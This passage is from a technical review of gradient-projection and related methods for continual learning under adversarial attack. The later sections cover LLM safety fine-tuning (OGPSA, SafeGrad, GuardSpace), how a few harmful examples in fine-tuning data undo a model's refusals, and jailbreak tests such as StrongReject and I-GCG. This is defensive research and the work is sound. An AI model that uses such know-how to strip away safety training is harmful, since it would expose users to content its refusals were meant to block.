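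A similar problem appeared with distillation, a defence that trains one network on the labels and then a second on the first one's output probabilities. On permuted MNIST with distillation, GEM and GPM lost clean accuracy about as fast as the unprotected network, and neither kept its robustness to PGD or AutoAttack. GPM did better with the gradient penalty or with adversarial training. The difference is surprising, since an exact projection keeps old outputs fixed whatever loss the new task uses. Updates along the weak directions that GPM leaves unprotected presumably caused the forgetting.

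Krukowski and colleagues combined EWC with a defence that trains on the whole box of allowed inputs, and clean accuracy fell to 58.8% on permuted MNIST and 16.0% on CIFAR-100. When they kept the defence but replaced EWC with their own method, accuracy was 98.0% and 67.5%. So the defence doesn't prevent learning, but EWC couldn't protect what the network had learned.

Mi and colleagues attribute the extra forgetting under adversarial training to cross-entropy loss, which pushes down each wrong class's score in proportion to the probability the network gives that class. An attack on an image from a new task raises the probabilities of wrong classes, including those from old tasks, so training on the attacked image pushes the old classes' scores down more than training on the clean one. In their tests on CIFAR-10 with 200 stored images, adversarial training raised the forgetting of clean images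 from 60.0 to 80.6 points in the class-incremental setting, and from 5.0 to 10.2 points when task labels were available at test time. This explanation can't apply directly to Ru and colleagues' CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet networks, because each task there has its own output layer, so training on a new task doesn't directly lower the old classes' scores.

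## Other ways to stay robust across tasks, and how projection compares

DGP stores directions from earlier tasks and keeps a few separate layers for each task. Other methods store old images, or a short code from which a second network can rebuild each task's weights. Most of them, like DGP, address a sequence of tasks with new classes each time. A few instead address attacks that change while the classes stay the same.

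### Replaying old images under attack

Replay mixes stored images from old tasks into each new training batch. Combined with adversarial training, it attacks the old images as well as the new ones and trains the network to classify both correctly. An early example is *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Ru and colleagues describe this method as selecting a key subset of the old data and optimising how training uses it, so it can't be used when the old data is gone.

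Mi and colleagues try to fix the two problems they found in this combination: adversarial training speeds up forgetting, and a small memory biases the gradients that the attack follows. Against the forgetting, they adjust the network's scores during training. If $h_i$ is the score for class $i$ and $n_i$ the number of training images of that class, the loss uses

$$h_i' = h_i - v_i, \qquad v_i = -\log\frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j} - \alpha_i.$$

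Old classes have few stored images, so $v_i$ is large and their scores drop. The constants $\alpha_i$ can widen the gap between old and new classes. Classes that haven't appeared yet get the average of the other classes' values.

Suppose a new class has 5,000 images and an old one has 100, with $\alpha_i = 0$. An attack on a new image raises the old class's score until it equals the correct class's score. If all other classes have negligible probability, the network gives the old class a probability of 0.5, and cross-entropy pushes its score down in proportion to that probability. The adjustment divides the old class's odds by 50, which reduces its probability to 1/51, or about 0.02, so cross-entropy barely lowers its score.

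The method counters the biased gradients by choosing more carefully which images to store. Adversarial training already runs ten steps of PGD on every image, so the method counts the steps at which the network misclassifies the image. Only images with fewer than five such steps can enter the memory. This excludes images close to the decision boundary, which a network with a small memory tends to overfit. Neither remedy adds noticeable training time.

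The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8 pixel levels, averaged over three runs. The starting point is replay with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a model's outputs on clean and attacked images.

| Data and stored images | With task label | With label and remedies | Without task label | Without label, with remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
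| CIFAR-10, 200 | 51.5% | 59.6% | 15.5% | 18.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 5,120 | 64.5% | 69.4% | 16.2% | 22.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 500 | 27.7% | 28.5% | 5.1% | 7.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 2,000 | 29.2% | 35.4% | 5.0% | 11.0% |

The remedies help in every row, but the CIFAR-10 scores with a task label are less impressive than they look because each of those tasks has only two classes. A network that always gave the same answer would score 50% under any attack.

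The scores with a task label are also probably a little too high. In most of these tests, accuracy is slightly higher under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD at the same budget, although AutoAttack contains stronger versions of PGD. This may be because AutoAttack stopped as soon as a wrong class from any task had the highest score. That isn't an error when the task label rules the class out.

With a task label, selecting which images to store seems to account for nearly all the gain. In the supplement by Mi and colleagues, selection alone raises accuracy under PGD attack on CIFAR-10 with 200 stored images from 51.3% to 59.5%, and the full method reaches 59.4%. Leaving out only the images on which PGD fooled the model at all ten steps works just as well (59.9%). Without a label, selection alone doesn't help, and the score adjustment matters more.

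The supplement also has some evidence of gradient masking. RayS attacks a network using only its decisions, not its gradients. With 200 stored CIFAR-10 images, plain replay withstood RayS on 7.6% of images, about half its AutoAttack score without a label. With the remedies, the two scores were close (17.5% and 18.4%). If both attacks had the same budget, gradient masking kept AutoAttack's gradient-based parts from finding some adversarial examples against plain replay, and the remedies largely prevented this.

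An adaptive attack, which applied the score adjustment while searching for adversarial images, was less informative because it was weaker than standard AutoAttack. It left 41.8% accuracy, while AutoAttack left 18.4%.

### Generating a separate set of weights for each task

SHIELD, the method of Krukowski and colleagues, protects the weights themselves. A hypernetwork $H$, which is a network whose output is the weights of another network, has its own weights $\Phi$. For task $t$ it takes a learned vector $e_t$ of between 24 and 512 numbers and produces the classifier's weights, $\theta_t = H(e_t; \Phi)$. Training on a new task changes $\Phi$, which could change the weights it generates for old tasks, so SHIELD adds a penalty:

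$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{s<t} \left\|H(e_s; \Phi^*) - H(e_s; \Phi)\right\|^2.$$

Here $\Phi^*$ is the hypernetwork before the new task. If the penalty stays at zero, every old classifier stays exactly the same, so its scores don't change on any input, including any image an attacker could make. Projection can't guarantee this, because all tasks share most of the weights and the protected directions come from only a sample of each old task's images. The drawback is that the hypernetwork has to reproduce a complete set of weights for every task.

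In practice, SHIELD comes close, with a clean BWT of −0.34 percentage points on split CIFAR-100. DGP's is worse, at −13 points, but the published table gives it as a fraction, −0.13, which makes it look better than SHIELD's. SHIELD's BWT must be in percentage points because one variant scores −8.39, and a fraction can't go below −1.

For robustness, SHIELD trains on the same score limits that it uses for its certificates. It computes them by interval bound propagation, which describes the box of allowed inputs by its centre $\mu$ and its half-width $r$ in each coordinate. A layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$ turns these into

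$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. With weights $(1, -1)$, a centre of $(0.5, 0.3)$ and half-widths of 0.1, the output lies between 0 and 0.4. ReLU then applies to each limit separately. At the last layer, SHIELD takes the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limits for all the others, and computes the cross-entropy on these worst-case scores. The full loss gives weight $\kappa$ to the ordinary cross-entropy and $1-\kappa$ to the worst case. For each task, $\kappa$ falls from 1 to 0.5 over the first half of training while the box grows from a point to its full size.

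The limits are safe but often too wide. For example, if two units copy the same pixel and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0. But interval arithmetic treats the units as independent, so if each can vary by ±0.1, it allows any result from −0.2 to 0.2. This excess grows over many layers.

Interval MixUp reduces the problem by training on blends of two images, $\lambda x_a + (1-\lambda)x_b$, with a smaller box around each blend:

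$$\epsilon' = |2\lambda - 1|\,\epsilon.$$

A 90:10 blend gets a box 80% of the full size, and a 50:50 blend gets none because it has no single correct class. The loss combines the cross-entropies for the two labels with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$.

### How much SHIELD's lead over DGP means

Under AutoAttack with a budget of 2 pixel levels, SHIELD scored 60.91% on split CIFAR-100, compared with 36.6% for DGP. On split miniImageNet, SHIELD scored 56.22% and DGP scored 32.1%. Interval MixUp raised SHIELD's scores on these two datasets to 63.08% and 57.9%. On permuted MNIST, the two methods scored about the same, with 80.91% for SHIELD and 81.6% for DGP.

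These leads are large, but the comparison isn't controlled. Krukowski and colleagues copied the scores for DGP and the other baselines from Ru and colleagues' paper. Unlike DGP's, SHIELD's CIFAR-100 network has biases, batch normalisation and much smaller fully connected layers. On that dataset, SHIELD was trained with Adam for 200 epochs per task and DGP with plain gradient descent for 100. On miniImageNet, SHIELD was trained for 50 epochs and DGP for 20. SHIELD's AutoAttack scores are averages over only two runs.

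These differences appear to matter a great deal, based on one of SHIELD's own tests. The test keeps $\kappa = 1$ throughout, so the worst-case loss has no effect and blended images are the classifier's only defence. The classifier still scored 56.58% under AutoAttack on split CIFAR-100, 20 points above DGP. Interval bounds therefore account for only about 6 points of SHIELD's lead, and the rest must come from the separate weights, the network or the training.

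Some of the attack results are also hard to reconcile. On miniImageNet, SHIELD's accuracy is lower under FGSM (53.08%) than under AutoAttack (56.22%), even though both attacks have the same budget and AutoAttack should lower accuracy at least as much. The FGSM figure averages three runs and the AutoAttack figure two, which could explain part of the gap, but the single-run tests show the same pattern. In one, accuracy under AutoAttack (59.2%) is higher than clean accuracy (55.2%), which is impossible for one network on the same images.

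SHIELD's PGD scores probably don't measure the same thing as DGP's. Ru and colleagues list two numbers for PGD on MNIST, 2 and 40 levels, and their results make sense only if 40 is the budget. Krukowski and colleagues seem to have used 2 as the budget and 40 as the step size. They call the corresponding number a step size when describing a further test on TinyImageNet. An undefended hypernetwork also kept 89.2% accuracy under their PGD on permuted MNIST, but only 4.0% under AutoAttack. On split CIFAR-100, the same reading would give SHIELD's PGD a budget of 1 level, compared with 4 for DGP's.

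On split CIFAR-100, SHIELD scored 45.4% under FGSM at 4 levels. If the FGSM and clean columns in Ru and colleagues' table are swapped, as Krukowski and colleagues assume, DGP scored 48.0% and GPM 53.7%. In that case, SHIELD's lead at 2 levels disappears at 4, at least under this weak attack. Krukowski and colleagues attribute the low FGSM scores to a mismatch with the training budget, which was about 1.3 levels on CIFAR-100. The AutoAttack tests on CIFAR-100 and the digits also exceeded the training budget, so certificates at that budget don't cover them. For the main MNIST results, the boxes had a half-width of about 2.5 levels, while AutoAttack's budget was 20.

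Krukowski and colleagues also write that Ru and colleagues observed that projection itself makes the model more susceptible to attack. The DGP paper reports no such observation, and SHIELD's own supplement describes DGP as notably more resilient than GEM and GPM.

SHIELD depends heavily on the task label. Without one, it generates every task's classifier, runs the image through all of them and uses the most confident prediction. Its accuracy under AutoAttack then falls to 15.2% on split CIFAR-100 and 12.7% on split miniImageNet. On permuted MNIST it stays at 79.8%, perhaps because a classifier trained on one shuffle of the pixels rarely makes confident predictions on another.

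### Projection with perturbed weights and data

Xiao and Lyu (2024), in *Improving Data-aware and Parameter-aware Robustness for Continual Learning*, keep GPM's projection and change the gradient that goes into it. Their method, RCL, looks for weights around which the loss is flat, so that later changes to the weights do less harm. At each step it moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there and projects it:

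$$\hat v = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(W)}{\|\nabla L(W)\|}, \qquad g' = (I - MM^\top)\,\nabla L(W + \hat v).$$

The update then applies to the original weights. For example, with the loss $L(w) = w^2$, $w = 1$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the update uses a gradient of 2.2 instead of 2. The steeper the curve, the larger the difference, so training moves away from sharp valleys.

RCL also blends pairs of images and adjusts the blending ratio to raise the loss. Another loss term pushes the features of different images apart and pulls the features of each image and its blends together. RCL doesn't train on images that an attacker has altered pixel by pixel, despite the word "robustness" in the paper's title.

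Xiao and Lyu tested it under attack, but only with FGSM, at perturbation budgets up to 0.01, or about 2.5 pixel levels. The table gives accuracy after the last task. DFGP is an earlier projection method that also perturbs weights and blended data.

| Sequence and FGSM budget | GPM | DFGP | RCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100, clean | 73.0% | 74.1% | 75.4% |
| Split CIFAR-100, 0.01 | 58.6% | 59.2% | 62.0% |
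| Split miniImageNet, clean | 61.6% | 69.9% | 71.3% |
| Split miniImageNet, 0.01 | 25.8% | 31.6% | 58.6% |

On CIFAR-100, RCL loses only slightly less accuracy under attack than GPM (13.4 points against 14.4), so most of its lead there comes from better clean accuracy. The gap is much larger on miniImageNet, where RCL loses 12.8 points and GPM loses 35.8. Either a flatter loss surface or gradient masking could explain this gap, and a one-step attack isn't enough to tell which. The scores also don't include each network's robustness just after it learned a task, so it's unclear whether RCL kept more of its robustness or had more to begin with.

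Xiao and Lyu compared eight continual learning methods and found that those with flatter loss surfaces had a lower loss on FGSM examples. This supports a link between a flatter loss surface and robustness, but the perturbation budget was only 0.001, about a quarter of the gap between adjacent 8-bit pixel values.

RCL and DGP could in principle work together. RCL changes the gradient before projection and reserves no extra directions, so adding it wouldn't leave DGP with fewer directions for its updates. The combination would still need a defence such as adversarial training, and a test under AutoAttack.

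### When the attacks change instead of the classes

A deployed classifier may keep the same classes while attackers find new methods, so it needs to learn a defence against each new attack without losing the earlier ones. AIR, from Zhou and Hua's *Defense without Forgetting* (2024), addresses this problem. According to Krukowski and colleagues, AIR uses unsupervised data augmentation to build general robustness, and Zhou and Hua tested it on sequences of only two or three stages.

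One such sequence on CIFAR-100 goes from clean images to FGSM and then to PGD. AIR's accuracy on the three stages was 47.1%, 27.3% and 23.0%, and EWC's was 48.4%, 22.5% and 16.6%. Krukowski and colleagues ran SHIELD on the same sequence and got 46.3%, 28.4% and 27.8%. SHIELD doesn't train on adversarial examples, so it has no attack-specific training to forget. Its network was a smaller version of AIR's, and the AIR scores again come from the original paper.

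These results don't show whether AIR or DGP is better. All three stages use the same images and classes, so the stages conflict much less in what the network has to learn. DGP would also fit this setting poorly, because it protects the network's old input gradients, which may need to change to defend better against a new attack.

### Perturbations in language tasks

*Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies adversarial perturbations to language models, mainly to reduce forgetting. Its method, AdvCL, freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Because text has no pixels to alter, AdvCL applies perturbations within an $\ell_2$ budget to the embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the model.

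AdvCL uses these perturbations in two ways. First, it trains on embeddings altered to raise the loss, as adversarial training does. Second, it alters embeddings to move the model's internal representation of a text towards the average representation from the previous task, and trains the model to give the right answer on these altered embeddings too. A penalty also stops the representations from clustering too tightly around the current task's average. AdvCL stores these averages but no text from earlier tasks.

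Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on six tasks in sequence, including detecting anger in tweets and writing headlines. Compared with plain sequential training, AdvCL raised the average final score from 55.2 to 56.6 and BWT from −2.1 to +0.4 points. Each task had only 200 test examples, so these small differences could partly be noise. They also report better robustness, but perturbations of embeddings and of pixels have no common scale, so one can't compare AdvCL's robustness with DGP's.

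### Comparing what the methods keep and what they withstood

Much of the difference between the published scores comes from the defence and the network. Replay reached about the same accuracy on split CIFAR-100 at an attack budget of 8 levels as DGP did at 2, but it used 2,000 old images, a ResNet-18 and adversarial training with many-step attacks, while DGP used a simpler network and a gradient penalty. Ru and colleagues say they chose small budgets because, at more typical ones, all the methods they tried, including DGP, lost much of their robustness after two or three new tasks.

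A fairer test would use the same network and defence for every method and change only how each one protects old tasks. Ru and colleagues did this for DGP and seven other training methods, but not for ordinary replay or generated weights. Until someone includes those too, projection's clearest advantage over replay is that it needs no old images, and SHIELD doesn't need them either.

The table covers the image methods for sequences of tasks. Budgets are in pixel levels, and the last column gives accuracy under the listed attack on split CIFAR-100 with a task label.

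| Method | What it keeps | What it assumes | Strongest attack | Budget on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGP | Protected directions, and a first and last layer for each task | Task label | AutoAttack | 2 | 36.6% |
| Replay with both remedies | 2,000 old images | Access to old data | AutoAttack | 8 | 35.4% |
| SHIELD | A hypernetwork and one short vector per task | Task label, or a guess at it | AutoAttack | 2 | 60.9% |
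| RCL | Protected directions | Task label, as in GPM | FGSM | 2.5 | 62.0% |

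## Projection in the fine-tuning of language models

In the image experiments, a few hundred stored pictures could represent each old task. A language model learns from a vast body of text before fine-tuning, and there is no fixed data set for the behaviour worth keeping, such as answering factual questions or refusing dangerous requests. Projection methods for these models therefore use a small sample to represent that behaviour, and any guarantee covers only that sample.

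### Orthogonal low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes fine-tuning cheaper by freezing a layer's weights $W$ and training a small addition to them, called an adapter:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

$B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and $r = 8$, the adapter has 65,536 numbers, while $W$ has 16.8 million.

Adapters for successive tasks can still interfere. *JumpLoRA* (Dragomir, Pintilie et al., 2026) describes two methods that use orthogonality to prevent this. O-LoRA adds a penalty to the loss when a new adapter isn't orthogonal to the earlier ones. InfLoRA projects the gradients onto the orthogonal complement of the earlier tasks' subspaces, so it needs no penalty.

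O-LoRA treats a finished adapter as a record of its task's gradients, so it doesn't need to store old data. But an adapter with $r = 8$ covers at most eight input directions, while the old task's layer inputs may span hundreds, so a new adapter can be orthogonal to the old one and still change the model's outputs on the old task. Both methods also protect only the earlier fine-tuning tasks, not everything the model learned in pretraining.

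Broad behaviour is hard to isolate in the weights. Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Weights to Features* that each weight serves many unrelated concepts, so protecting it for one task also restricts others. In their tests, protecting weights for one task constrained other tasks' features 91% to 96% as strongly as that task's own features. This objection applies less directly to projection, which protects directions rather than individual weights.

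### OGPSA: protecting general ability during safety training

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but it can make the model worse at other tasks, a loss known as the alignment tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, treat part of this loss as forgetting. Their method is called Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA).

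1. Choose small reference sets for the abilities to protect. The main experiments use 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones.
2. Every $K$ steps, compute the gradient of the loss on a batch from each set. Turn these reference gradients into orthonormal directions, the columns of $U$, by subtracting from each one its components along those before it.
3. At every step, replace the safety gradient $g$ with $\tilde g = g - UU^\top g$ and update the weights with $\tilde g$.

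As in OGD, a small step at right angles to the stored gradients leaves the reference losses unchanged to first order. Sun and colleagues also prove that, among directions that meet this condition, $-\tilde g$ improves safety most steeply. The guarantee covers the sampled reference losses near the weights where OGPSA computed their gradients, but does not directly cover benchmark scores. If the optimiser is Adam, its rescaling can restore part of what the projection removed. Unlike A-GEM, OGPSA also blocks movement that would help the protected abilities.

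OGPSA protects only two directions in a model of about 7 billion weights, so it won't run out of unprotected directions for learning, as GPM can. But its protection is narrow and soon becomes outdated, so Sun and colleagues refresh the directions every 30 steps in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on example answers, and every 5 steps in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. With 10,000 examples and batches of 128, this means about 8 refreshes in SFT and 16 in DPO.

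After SFT on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, was 3.6% with refreshed directions, 1.0% with directions fixed at the start and 0.8% without projection. In DPO, projection with directions refreshed every two steps raised the score on StrongReject, a safety test, to 80.6%, compared with 63.6% without projection. The first-order argument can't explain this rise, because projection only removes parts of the safety gradient.

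### How to read the average gain

The main experiment applies SFT and then DPO to two models that can already follow instructions. The table gives five of the ten benchmark scores, in percent. WildChat and StrongReject measure safety, MMLU tests knowledge across many subjects, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B: before | SFT, DPO | With OGPSA | Llama3.1-8B: before | SFT, DPO | With OGPSA |
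|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 |
| StrongReject | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| SimpleQA | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| MMLU | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| IFEval | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |

Sun and colleagues summarise all ten scores as an average gain. OGPSA raises it from 33.98% to 42.74% on Qwen and from 19.74% to 32.98% on Llama. They give no formula, but the mean relative change from the starting model reproduces all four figures:

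$$\text{average gain} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{s_b - s_b^{\text{before}}}{s_b^{\text{before}}}.$$

Here $s_b$ is the score on benchmark $b$. Dividing by the starting score gives great weight to benchmarks that start near zero. On Qwen, the difference between 0.5% and 3.0% on SimpleQA accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points that OGPSA adds. On Llama, SimpleQA accounts for 15.8 points, more than the total increase of 13.2, so the other nine benchmarks together lower the average gain slightly. A plain average of the ten scores rises from 66.4% to 68.2% on Qwen and from 57.7% to 60.8% on Llama.

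The SimpleQA score may have fallen because the model learned to decline factual questions, rather than because it lost knowledge, since every target answer in the safety data is a refusal. In a separate SFT test, a reference set containing only maths problems restored the score to 3.4%, so the protection doesn't seem to depend on truthful answers in the reference set.

The IFEval results are better evidence for OGPSA, which raised scores by 12 points on Qwen and 14 on Llama. Sun and colleagues don't report error bars, but differences this large are less likely to be noise. In SFT on Qwen, OGPSA also had a higher average gain than GPM (39.1% against 32.6%), though the entire lead again comes from SimpleQA.

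### The AdvGLUE scores

The main comparison has only one robustness test, AdvGLUE, which is a fixed benchmark of language-understanding questions with adversarially altered wording. The table also includes two simpler remedies: averaging the weights from before and after safety training, and mixing 10,000 general examples into the safety data.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
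| Before safety training | 77.55% | 46.30% |
| SFT, then DPO | 66.92% | 34.51% |
| With OGPSA | 72.35% | 43.73% |
| With weight averaging | 72.28% | 43.67% |
| With general data | 74.92% | 44.71% |

OGPSA recovers about half of the AdvGLUE loss on Qwen and more than three quarters on Llama. Weight averaging recovers as much, and general data slightly more, but both lose much more safety on StrongReject. Without scores on the unaltered questions, it's unclear how much of the AdvGLUE loss is in robustness rather than ordinary accuracy. AdvGLUE also uses the same questions for every model, so a model can keep its score and still be vulnerable to text chosen to fool that model.

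### SafeGrad: removing conflict with safety

The reverse problem arises when a company lets customers fine-tune a model that already refuses harmful requests. A few harmful examples in the customer's data can undo much of that training. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, compare the customer's gradient $g_{\text{user}}$ with an alignment gradient $g_{\text{align}}$, computed on a small set of trusted safety examples. If their dot product is negative, SafeGrad projects the customer's gradient as A-GEM does. Unlike A-GEM, it then adds the alignment gradient, whether or not the two conflicted:

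$$g_{\text{final}} = g'_{\text{user}} + \rho\, g_{\text{align}}.$$

Here $g'_{\text{user}}$ is the customer's gradient after any projection, and $\rho$ sets the weight of the alignment gradient.

The alignment loss is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's word probabilities on the safety examples have moved from the original model's.

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B to classify the sentiment of sentences, on data with 5% to 25% harmful examples. The harmful score, the share of answers to harmful requests that a classifier flagged as unsafe, averaged 4.0% with SafeGrad and 49.4% with plain fine-tuning. Task accuracy was almost the same (93.7% and 94.3%).

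Projection may not account for most of the improvement. With a quarter of the data harmful, the average cosine similarity between the two gradients was only −0.05. Removing a conflict of that size reduces the customer gradient's squared length by 0.25%, though small effects in a consistent direction can add up. The choice of alignment loss clearly matters. With ten safety examples and the same projection, the harmful score was 4.6% with the KL loss and 31.5% with ordinary cross-entropy. The main comparisons don't include the KL loss without projection, so they can't separate the effect of the loss from that of projection.

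At SafeGrad's first step, the KL loss is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so there is no alignment direction to project against. The method can therefore correct drift only after some has occurred.

SafeGrad needs very few safety examples, perhaps because the examples' gradients are so similar. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that these gradients lie in a low-rank subspace, and that one example's subspace is very similar to a whole batch's.

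### GuardSpace: keeping outputs fixed on harmful prompts

GuardSpace, from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, is closer to Adam-NSCL. It records layer inputs $X$ on harmful prompts that the original model refuses, finds the null space of their covariance, and builds the projector $P$ onto that space into the adapter:

$$W' + BAP, \qquad PX = 0.$$

$BAPX$ stays zero however $A$ and $B$ change, so the layer's output on the recorded inputs stays the same. Adam can't undo this protection, because the projection is part of the model instead of a correction to the gradient.

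Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on maths problems with 10% harmful data. The harmful score was 56.0% with ordinary LoRA and 3.6% with GuardSpace. When they removed GuardSpace's projector but kept its other component, a special starting point for the adapter, the score was 52.0%. Maths accuracy was 28.6% without the projector and 28.0% with it, so here the projector accounted for most of the reduction in harmful score and barely lowered accuracy.

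The guarantee is probably approximate in practice. Zhang and colleagues use 520 prompts, which even at ten tokens each would give 5,200 input vectors, more than the 4,096 inputs of many of the model's layers. An exact null space would then usually contain only the zero vector. Covering more prompts also lowered the harmful score, from 24.8% with 120 prompts to between 4% and 6% with more than 220.

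### Objections to safety subspaces

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, question whether safety has its own directions in a model's weights. They fine-tuned a model on maths problems and harmful examples, then removed from the update the main directions in which alignment training had changed the weights. Usefulness and harmfulness fell together, and usefulness fell faster than when they removed random directions.

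This doesn't contradict GuardSpace's result. Ponkshe and colleagues removed directions from a finished update, whereas GuardSpace restricts training from the start, so the model can learn the task in the directions that remain. Ponkshe and colleagues also derived their directions from weight changes, while GuardSpace derives them from layer inputs.

Another objection is that curvature can bend fine-tuning towards the safety-sensitive directions even when it starts at right angles to them, as Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. Under the paper's conditions, movement along these directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time $t$, and the safety loss at least as fast as $t^4$. At that rate, doubling the training time multiplies this loss by 16.

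The theorem describes ordinary gradient descent, so it doesn't directly apply to a method that projects every step. If no step moves along a fixed set of directions, the total update doesn't either. The remaining risk is that the sensitive directions change, and Springer and colleagues say projections must track them. OGPSA's results with fixed directions are consistent with this.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) finds that harmless data can damage refusals without conflicting examples, so gradient conflict isn't the only cause of lost safety. In such cases, a projection triggered by conflict may do nothing, leaving SafeGrad to rely on its added alignment gradient. Replay is also a strong alternative to projection. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) tested A-GEM and several other continual learning methods. The best one replays safety examples and keeps the model's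 output scores on them close to their old values.

### Ordinary requests and optimised attacks

The safety tests differ in how hard they try to defeat the model.

| Method | Test | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGrad | BeaverTails | Ordinary harmful requests |
| GuardSpace | Unseen malicious prompts, HEx-PHI | Ordinary harmful requests |
| OGPSA | XSTest, WildChat, stereotype questions | Ordinary unsafe or toxic requests |
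| OGPSA | StrongReject | Requests reworded by two jailbreak methods |
| OGPSA | I-GCG | Text optimised against the tested model |

Sun and colleagues don't specify whether they generated new StrongReject prompts for each model. I-GCG is the only test that clearly searches for each model's own weaknesses, and unlike AdvCL's perturbations of embeddings, it changes the text. It succeeded against the original Qwen model 82% of the time. OGPSA lowered the attack's success rate from 32% to 26% after SFT and from 54% to 24% after DPO. Sun and colleagues didn't report I-GCG results for the sequential pipeline.

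OGPSA protects a model's general ability while safety training makes it more robust to attack, so these I-GCG results measure robustness gained during training. They don't show that projection preserves robustness a model already has.

SafeGrad and GuardSpace try to preserve existing safety, but their main tests measure only whether the model still refuses ordinary harmful requests. This is closer to clean accuracy on an old task than to robust accuracy. GEM's results on permuted MNIST showed that accuracy can collapse under attack even when it stays high on ordinary inputs. Testing whether robustness survives would require running an optimised attack on the model before and after fine-tuning, with new prompts each time.
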